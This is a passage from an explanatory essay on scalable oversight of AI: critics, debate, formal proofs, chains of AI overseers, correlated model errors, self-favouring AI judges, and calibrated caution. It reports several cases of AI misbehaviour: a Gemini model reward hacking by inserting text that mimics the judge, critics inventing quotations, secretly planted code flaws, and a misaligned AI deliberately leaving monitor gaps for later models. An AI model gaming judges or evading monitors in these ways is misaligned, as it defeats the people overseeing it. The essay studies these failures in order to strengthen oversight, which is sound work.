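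Whether these people pass the removal test depends on how much harm false alarms do. Without them, the list would have had about as many real bugs but more invented ones. Invented bugs waste time in ordinary code review, and in oversight they could also lead people to ignore real warnings. When the critic reported problems in answers that an earlier reviewer had called flawless, a second reviewer found only 24 percent of those problems to be substantial. The human contribution may shrink as critics invent fewer bugs. The experiment also used short pieces of code and ordinary contractors, and McAleese and colleagues think that some people could certainly beat the critic.

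Elasky and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of the strong model criticised it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They scored the judge by giving equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Compared with giving the judge only the proposer's explanation, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no significant difference in the other two.

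The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairings that gained nothing, researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts. The judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those it reached with one. This looks much like automation bias in a machine. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

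Where the critic helped, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. Such a judge is therefore useful mainly as protection against a critic that lies, but none of these critics was told to lie. The same applies to a person in the judge's place. If they check the critic's claims and can recognise a false one, they make it harder for a misaligned critic to mislead the organisation, even if they make no difference to accuracy when the critic is honest.

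### Two AIs argue before a judge

If an AI critic doesn't mention a fault, the reviewer has no criticism of it to check. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to solve this by giving another AI a reason to point the fault out. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers, a judge decides which one is right, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

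Suppose investigators want to know whether an AI agent had permission to copy a customer database. The record of its work is 40,000 pages long, and the judge has time to read ten. One AI argues that the agent had permission, and cites a page where a manager wrote "go ahead". The other replies that the manager was answering a request to copy a test database of invented customers. The judge reads the request, which mentions only "the copy we discussed". The first AI then cites an earlier page where the manager and the agent discussed copying the real database. The second cites a message from an hour later, in which the manager told the agent to use invented customers instead. The first AI can cite no later message, so the judge decides that the agent did not have permission.

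The judge has read only four of the 40,000 pages, because each AI searched the record and the dispute narrowed until a single page could settle it. This works only if the second AI finds the decisive message and shows it to the judge, and if nobody has altered the record.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

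### What debate could do in theory

The mathematical case for debate is easiest to understand through games. Suppose a game lasts 50 moves with 30 choices at each move, which gives about 7 × 10⁷³ ways to play it. An AI claims that the first player can always force a win. Nobody could check this by going through every possible game. But two perfect players could play one game, with the AI that made the claim moving first. If the claim is true, that AI wins whatever its opponent does, and if it is false, the opponent can stop it from winning. The judge only has to know the rules and follow 50 moves.

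More generally, Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, which is a rough stand-in for what is practical. In complexity theory, PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with memory limited in the same way, even if it needed an astronomically long time. With only a written proof from one AI, the same judge could decide questions in the class NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

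The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which is far beyond any computer in a game like the one above. It also assumes that each debater tries to win, that the judge makes no mistake in the final check, and that the question has an exact answer. Later theory relaxes some of these assumptions. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2023 protocol in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computing time and a dishonest one gains no advantage from using exponentially more.

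The theorem does not require the judge to be human. Any procedure that can reliably make the final check will do, and a short program is better than a person at checking who won a board game. People are needed when the final check depends on something only they can supply, such as whether they would accept a particular outcome, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will judge it without error.

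### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Suppose an AI defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. Exactly one step is wrong, but finding it would take more computing power than either AI has. The opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere, but it could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two apart. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The AI that made the argument may not know which step is wrong either, so cross-examining it may not help.

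*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick a claim whose estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99 percent chance of being right. These estimates imply one error on average, which is a good reason to doubt a conclusion that needs every step. The estimate is almost right for the 99 sound steps and badly wrong for the faulty one. The prover has no good reply because it can't find the faulty step either.

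An honest prover could face the same small doubts about 100 sound steps. The guarantee therefore covers only questions where the right answer does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Some honest arguments fail this condition, since one wrong step can invalidate a long mathematical proof. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem does not directly apply to their short exchanges, so their experiments give little idea of how often it would occur in practice.

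### Debates with real judges

Much of the early evidence came from questions about short stories that the judge had not read. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, human and AI judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, because the debaters could quote the story. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. But Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage weakened when judges could see the story. Debate had apparently helped in part by finding evidence, which would still help someone with 40,000 pages to read.

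Consultancy is also a weak baseline in these experiments. The consultant usually had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance. An assistant that chose its own answer and was right nine times out of ten would be much harder to beat.

Human judges also did better with debate in two more recent studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of the model Claude Opus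 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, debate on COVID-19 | 63% | 70% |
| People, consultancy on COVID-19 | 61% | 60% |
| People, debate on unfamiliar science | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy on unfamiliar science | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, confidence-weighted vote after debate | 46% | 65% |
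| GPT-5.2, debate on unfamiliar science | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, same debates | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same debates | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, same debates | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same debates | 85% | 79% |

The rise from 41 to 58 percent is statistically significant, but the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, too few to rule out that their final answers were no better than guesses. These judges also started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of their gain may have come from a starting score that was low by chance.

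Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than letting the judges talk to each other. Groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5 percent of the time, or 65.3 percent when more confident members' votes counted for more. When people discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. An organisation could act on those confident judgements and send the rest to someone else.

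On these questions, people fail the removal test badly. Each of the five AI judges in the table was more accurate before reading a debate than people were after it, even when people voted. But the AI judges probably knew many of the answers from their training data, and the researchers had deliberately included people who were wrong. So the comparison mostly measures who knew more about the topics, and is weak evidence of who judges arguments better when neither knows the answer.

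Carro and colleagues tried to account for this by instructing AI judges to hold a false belief. Debate then corrected few of them. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20. The researchers conclude that people may benefit from debate where weaker AI judges do not. That conclusion seems too strong for this test, because a model that keeps to a false belief may be following its instructions rather than making a mistake.

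### Training with an AI judge

Debate can also affect how an AI behaves, because developers can train it on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with an AI judge instead of a person. They trained one Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller, weaker one judged whether its final answers were right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

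Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, which gave higher and higher rewards as the model's answers became less accurate. The model began inserting text that imitated the judge's or critic's comments, and 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such text. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

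The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long criticism, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

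An AI judge could therefore do all the judging here, and far faster than people. Humans contributed by setting up the contest. The researchers noticed that the critic was winning too easily and changed the rules, and training would probably have gone wrong if they hadn't. They could spot the problem from the length of the critic's output and its success rate, but they needed the correct answers to measure whether the new rules worked. They would have no such answers for a question such as whether a safety plan is adequate.

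### When people already know the AI's answer

In most debate experiments, judges don't know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. Real overseers often know or can guess, and this can influence how they read the evidence. Recchia and colleagues tested how confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes, affects people who know that an AI is usually right.

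In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI alone 75 percent. After questioning the AI, people were right 71 percent of the time, significantly less often than the AI. Half of them had first read arguments the AI wrote for both answers. Reading the arguments did not significantly change people's overall accuracy, but those who read them did better on the questions where the AI was wrong.

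People had much more time in the second study. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects, and showed them GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75 percent of the time. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and ended up right 74 percent of the time. A group that also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up did no better, at 73 percent. The online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for every correct answer.

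These people fail the removal test on accuracy. But the study also included ten people who did the research without any AI, and they were right 73 percent of the time. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, although two others did very badly. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, a reviewer who is right 73 percent of the time working independently could be more useful than one who is right 74 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer, because the first is less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Organisations could ask reviewers to do their research and record a judgement before they see the AI's conclusion.

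Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI tended to do worse. The researchers suggest that people may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the AI when they did not. This strategy is sensible, but it will help less as AI systems become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

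### Proofs that a small program can check

With a formal proof, people don't have to trust the AI or anyone's judgement of its reasoning. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

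Mathematicians normally check such work by reading it, which can take months or years for a major result. If each family took a month, one mathematician would need 31 years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao in 2025 on long proofs in AI training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those".

Many of the manuscripts therefore come with a version in Lean, which Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The author writes the theorem as an exact formal statement and the proof as a series of steps, and a small program at the core of Lean checks that every step follows from the rules. This check requires no understanding of why the proof works. As long as the program has no faults,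 a theorem whose proof passes the check holds no matter who wrote the proof, even if it was a misaligned AI.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of OpenAI's main results had a formal version. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. Lean would catch a sign error, which a tired reader might miss.

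Even when a proof has been confirmed valid, people still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. This means reading the definitions and looking for missing conditions or unwanted assumptions. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 minus 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this could accept a true theorem that means something different from what they had in mind. A statement's assumptions can also contradict one another, in which case any conclusion follows.

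The same problem arises in software. A programmer could ask for a proof that the function from the CriticGPT example opens only files whose path starts with /safedir. An AI could supply a correct proof, and the function would still open files in /safedir2. The mistake would be in the statement being proved. A critic or an attentive person might find it more easily there, because the statement may be one line long while the program has thousands of lines.

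A valid proof also establishes only what its statement covers, so Lean can confirm a theorem but not how it was found or whether it is new. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. It was also unclear what the experts had confirmed. Engadget reported that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

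Some questions that matter for oversight can be put in this form, but many cannot.

| Question | Could a formal proof settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| Does this function open only files in the approved folder? | Yes, given an exact description of how the computer handles files |
| Can an agent's account change the rule for approving code? | Yes for the software, but not if the agent can steal a person's password |
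| Did the agent have permission to copy the database? | No, this depends on records of what happened |
| Will this policing plan make the city safer? | No, this depends on how people will behave |
| Does this AI pursue ends its developers did not intend? | Not at present, because nobody has an exact definition of those ends |

For the questions that do fit, people have no useful part in checking the steps, because the program is faster and more reliable. People contribute by choosing what to prove and making sure that the statement expresses it. An AI could help by translating the statement back into plain English or by looking for strange cases that it allows, such as /safedir2. But an AI judge working alone could only compare the statement with what people had told it they wanted, and people often discover that they left something out when they see an example.

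## Chains of AI overseers and whether their errors are independent

People who cannot judge an AI's work, even with help from a critic or a debate, might still be able to judge a weaker AI, and that AI might be able to judge a slightly stronger one. In chained oversight, people check the weaker AI until they trust it, that AI helps them supervise a stronger one, and the stronger one then supervises the next. Each overseer only has to judge an AI slightly more capable than itself, but the last AI in the chain could be far beyond what people could judge themselves.

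A chain of AI overseers works only if each AI oversees the next one reliably. If the second AI deceives the first, people will treat the second as trustworthy and put it in charge of overseeing the third.

### Short steps and long chains

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a chain would hold. They treat each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to get past it. The Elo formula, which comes from chess, turns the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. The weaker side wins with probability

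1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

which is 50 percent when the gap is zero and about 9 percent when it is 400 points.

A chain of AI overseers divides one large capability gap into several smaller ones, so oversight is more likely to succeed at each step. But the chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose catching an AI is easier than evading an overseer, so overseers perform as if they were rated 400 points higher, and suppose the chain must span a gap of 400 points in general ability. With one link, the advantage cancels out the gap, so the overseer wins half the time. With two links, each overseer faces a gap of only 200 points and wins 76 percent of the time, so both links hold 58 percent of the time. The chance that every link holds falls to 56 percent with three links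 and 52 percent with four. The table also shows results without the advantage and with a larger gap.

| Links | No advantage, gap of 400 | Advantage of 400, gap of 400 | Advantage of 400, gap of 1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 13% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 44% | 19% |

A longer chain helps oversee a much stronger AI if the overseers have an advantage, but even then the best chain for the 1,200-point gap fails about four times in five. Without an advantage, a chain is worse than a single overseer.

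A developer might also have to build a new chain for each generation of AI. If each chain independently had a 90 percent chance of working, there would be only a 48 percent chance that seven in a row would work.

### Testing the links with games

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games, with each model taking both sides. They gave each model two ratings, one as overseer and one as opponent, chosen to best predict how often it beat each of the others. They then compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer.

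They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise steadily and level off. A simple counting game broadly followed this pattern, since a model that has found the winning strategy cannot improve further.

In Mafia, one player secretly works against five villagers, who try to identify the culprit and vote them out. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. The other two games were Backdoor Code and Wargames. From the fitted ratings, the researchers calculated that the best possible chain would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The rates fall as the AI at the top of the chain gets stronger.

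Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, even though it looks much better than the other games' rates.

The games differed in whether overseers or opponents gained more from general ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster than overseers as their general ability increased. It might therefore help developers to look for forms of oversight in which extra ability mostly helps the overseer.

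These figures are a weak guide to real oversight. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of only 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues also calculated the results for chains from single links, without running a chain, and they note that real links may depend on one another. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and pretending to escape in a game is very different from escaping. Finally, an overseer that wins a game has only caught its opponent, but a chain requires the opponent to become trustworthy enough to supervise the next AI.

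Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a chain is safe because each step in it is small.

### Whether AI overseers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the links' chances of holding assumes that they fail independently. If links tended to fail together, the chain would hold more often. Two links that each hold 76 percent of the time would both hold 58 percent of the time if independent, but 76 percent if they always failed together.

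Correlated errors make an AI overseer less likely to catch the mistakes of the AI it watches. They also reduce the value of a second overseer checking the same action, which adds little if it tends to miss the same problems as the first.

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds chance. Their score, called CAPA, is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement.

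Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3 percent, so they would agree on 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their score is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model assigned to each option.

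Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. If that continues, AI overseers' errors will become less independent just as people come to rely on those overseers more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a simpler measure. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

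Part of this may have an innocent explanation. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, and accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes.

Forecasts avoid the problem of faulty answer keys because they can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier work, so the comparison is only rough.

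Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to only 1.3.

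Voting can have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting did not always select its answer.

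An overseer needs to know how often a second model will repeat a mistake instead of catching it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure close to this. When at least one of two models is wrong, it measures how often both give the same wrong answer. But all of these measures concern ordinary mistakes, and models that get the same exam questions wrong may not overlook the same misconduct by an AI agent.

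### Judges that favour similar models

Similar models may also judge each other too kindly. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges tended to favour models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

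Kim and colleagues explain how shared errors can produce this. A judge that compares answers with its own will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, and reject a right answer that it doesn't know. In a chain, the weaker overseer would then mark the stronger AI down on exactly the questions where the stronger AI knows better.

However, a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers does not necessarily learn all of the weaker model's mistakes. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, larger models were right 75.1 percent of the time at the start, while smaller models that had received extra training on the tasks were right 79.2 percent of the time. After training on the smaller models' answers, the larger ones were right 82.5 percent of the time. They gained most on tasks where the two had differed most at the start, which suggests that a model learns more from a supervisor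 that differs more from it.

A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, rather than out of favouritism. To separate the two, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) took answers from one family of models and compared how much judges from that family and other judges supported them. Support from same-family judges was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher in all four families tested. Judges also tended to prefer text that they could easily predict, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

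Hiding the author's name from the judge is unlikely to solve this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling judges who had written each answer reduced this preference by about 8 percent. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' ratings with human ones and found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family.

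A preference of a few points could easily decide which of two similar answers wins, but it probably matters less when a monitor is looking for an agent that steals passwords. Awuni and colleagues also found that when they swapped the order of two answers, the judges reversed their choice of winner 55.4 percent of the time.

### When AI builds the monitors

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers already use models to screen training environments and monitor AI training, while people review only part of what the models flag. AI also writes most of the new code at one leading developer, so it may well write some of the software that will monitor later models.

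Suppose an AI writes a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever an agent opens a file of passwords. The AI thinks of four ways to open the file and writes a check for each. It then writes tests for the same four ways, and the monitor passes them all. The monitor misses a fifth way, and the test results don't reveal the gap. A similar model might not think of the fifth way either, which would give some protection. But a more capable successor might, and an agent could also stumble on it by accident.

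*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that a misaligned AI could also leave such a gap on purpose for a later model to exploit. The earlier model would need a reason to help, such as expecting the later one to share its aims. An accidental gap requires no motive, so it is the more likely problem for now.

People can partly break this circle by testing the monitor on violations its AI author has never seen. If they plant 300 and the monitor catches every one, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses less than 1 percent of violations of that kind, though they would still know little about other kinds. They also need to know what activity the monitor receives, since even a perfect monitor can't catch violations in the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators run agents' activity through the live system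 to check whether it is monitored, and ask what share of activity is exempt.

### Choosing a different overseer

Using an overseer from a different company seems to reduce correlated errors only a little. On the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues analysed, models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for other similarities. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

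Different training data might help more, but companies seldom publish enough for a buyer to tell whether two models' data differ. A buyer would do better to test both models on cases with known answers and choose an overseer that catches the other model's mistakes.

People could also use a weaker model that they have studied for years. They would know more about how it fails, and it would probably be less able to plan a deception, but it would also be easier to deceive. In the Elo model, replacing an evenly matched overseer with one rated 200 points lower cuts the overseer's chance of winning from 50 to 24 percent. Weaker judges may also be less fair, since Goel and colleagues found that similarity had a greater effect on the verdicts of small models.

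### Overseers built for the job

An overseer can be good at oversight even if it is weaker in general than the AI it oversees. Developers can train an assistant specifically for oversight, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, and such an assistant might be superhuman at one part of oversight long before any AI is superhuman at most tasks.

Many oversight tasks suit this kind of training because they are hard to do but easy to check. An assistant might try millions of messages to find one that makes a model give dangerous advice, and a person can then check that message by sending it to the model. Developers can reward the assistant for each success and so train it on far more examples than people could write. They could then test whether the assistant helps people by checking whether its users answer questions about the AI under study more accurately than people without it.

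This works less well when findings are hard to confirm, as they may be when an assistant claims that an AI deliberately did poor safety research. Developers may also be tempted to train the main AI until the assistant stops finding faults, but this could teach that AI to hide them. Using the assistant only for audits avoids much of that risk, but then developers can't use its findings to train better behaviour.

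### Setting the error rate in advance

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust how cautious a system is until harm occurs no more often than people have chosen to allow. They do not try to make overseers more reliable.

An AI agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing or asking a person, and scores how useful each would be. Several weaker AI overseers then score every action. The more their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default, the larger the action's penalty. The system multiplies the penalty by a caution level, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness score, and takes the action with the highest remaining score. At a high enough caution level, it always chooses the default.

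The caution level rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each safe one. If people set a target harm rate of 5 percent, a harmful action raises the level 19 times as much as a safe action lowers it. The level therefore settles where about one action in 20 does harm, or fewer if the agent rarely tries anything harmful.

The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The quickest solution, which never had a planted flaw, served as the default. The overseers were ten runs of a weaker model, and each run saw the proposed change and four randomly chosen files.

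| Rule | Accepted solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but safety greatly reduced performance. At the 5 percent target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always playing safe. Caution reduced performance much less in text-based adventure games. With a 15 percent target, the agent committed violations on 12.7 percent of its moves instead of 21.5 percent and scored about as well as it did without oversight.

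The guarantee does not require the overseers' errors to be independent. If the overseers all judge badly in the same way, the caution level rises and the system becomes less useful, but harm should still stay near the target. The guarantee fails if every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, because the action then has no penalty and raising the caution level cannot stop it.

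The method also depends on people discovering which actions did harm. If they discover only half of the harmful actions, the system treats the rest as safe and becomes less cautious, so a target of 5 percent could allow a true rate of 10 percent. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee survives short delays and random errors in this feedback, but a misaligned AI would have good reason to make its harm hard to find. They also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It learns by letting some harm happen, which is acceptable only when people can repair the damage.

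### The person at the bottom of the chain

A person at the bottom of a chain deals directly with the weakest AI and hears about the others through reports. If problems at the top must pass through four overseers, and each passes on 90 percent of the problems it learns about, the person will hear of only about 66 percent. The person can avoid this filtering by reading some of the strongest AI's records directly, though they may not understand all of them.

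People probably contribute most when they choose and test the first AI. They can still check its work, and a fault they miss could affect every later link in the chain. Their contribution to its routine work is likely to shrink once it has proved reliable. The strength of this first link is unknown because the experiments by Engels and colleagues had no human players.

People can also help by checking AI overseers for shared biases, even if the AIs judge individual cases better. Awuni and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Two people agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, and the researchers excluded a third person's judgements for poor quality. The remaining judgements still helped to show that answer quality did not explain the models' preference for answers from their own family. Another AI would have been a poorer check because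 it might have had a similar preference.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as harm, which action is a safe default, and how much harm is acceptable. An AI can suggest answers and explain the downsides of each. But if people let a misaligned AI set the limit on harm, it could choose a higher one, and the method would enforce only that higher limit.

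## Looking inside the model

A person at the bottom of a chain of AI overseers learns about the strongest AI mostly from weaker AIs' reports. Interpretability, the study of what a model computes by examining its internal activity, offers evidence that does not depend on what any AI chooses to say. An AI that writes a false report still has to work out what to write, and that work may leave traces of what it knows or wants. If people could read those traces reliably, they would still have trustworthy evidence even if the AI controlled every report, and the argument's second premise would be false.

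The traces are only numbers, though, and someone has to work out what they mean.

### Turning numbers into names

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers. Suppose one pattern is (1, 0, 1) and another is (0, 1, 1). The activation (3, 1, 4) contains the first pattern at strength 3 and the second at strength 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers don't know the patterns in advance.

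Researchers often find patterns in a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a very large number of recorded activations. It learns a large set of these patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. The researchers then collect the passages of text where each feature is strongest. None of these steps requires anyone to understand the text. Naming a feature does, so a person reads its passages and proposes a name, or another AI does this if there are too many features for people.

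Suppose a feature is most active on passages about passwords, door codes and bank PINs. Both "passwords" and "things people hide" would fit as names. If the feature became active while an AI wrote a safety report, an overseer would draw very different conclusions from the two names. Researchers can check which name better predicts where the feature appears in new text. They can also strengthen or remove the feature and see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests can rule out bad names, but several names may still fit the results.

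When people already know what they are looking for, they can use a probe. They record the model's activations on, say, true and false statements, and find the pattern that best separates the two groups. A person names the concept before the search begins. A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and it may pick up some other difference between the groups, such as their tone.

### Concepts without names

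An AI that is superhuman at a task may use ideas that people have no words for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that went with its plans, preferring patterns in which most of the numbers were zero. They first tried the method on strategic themes that people had already labelled. The resulting patterns held in about 92 percent of test cases, and strengthening them made AlphaZero better at puzzles on the same theme, so AlphaZero was apparently using them. For the new concepts, they kept only patterns that contained something absent from human games and that another AI could learn from.

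The researchers turned each new, unnamed concept into a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had planned, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

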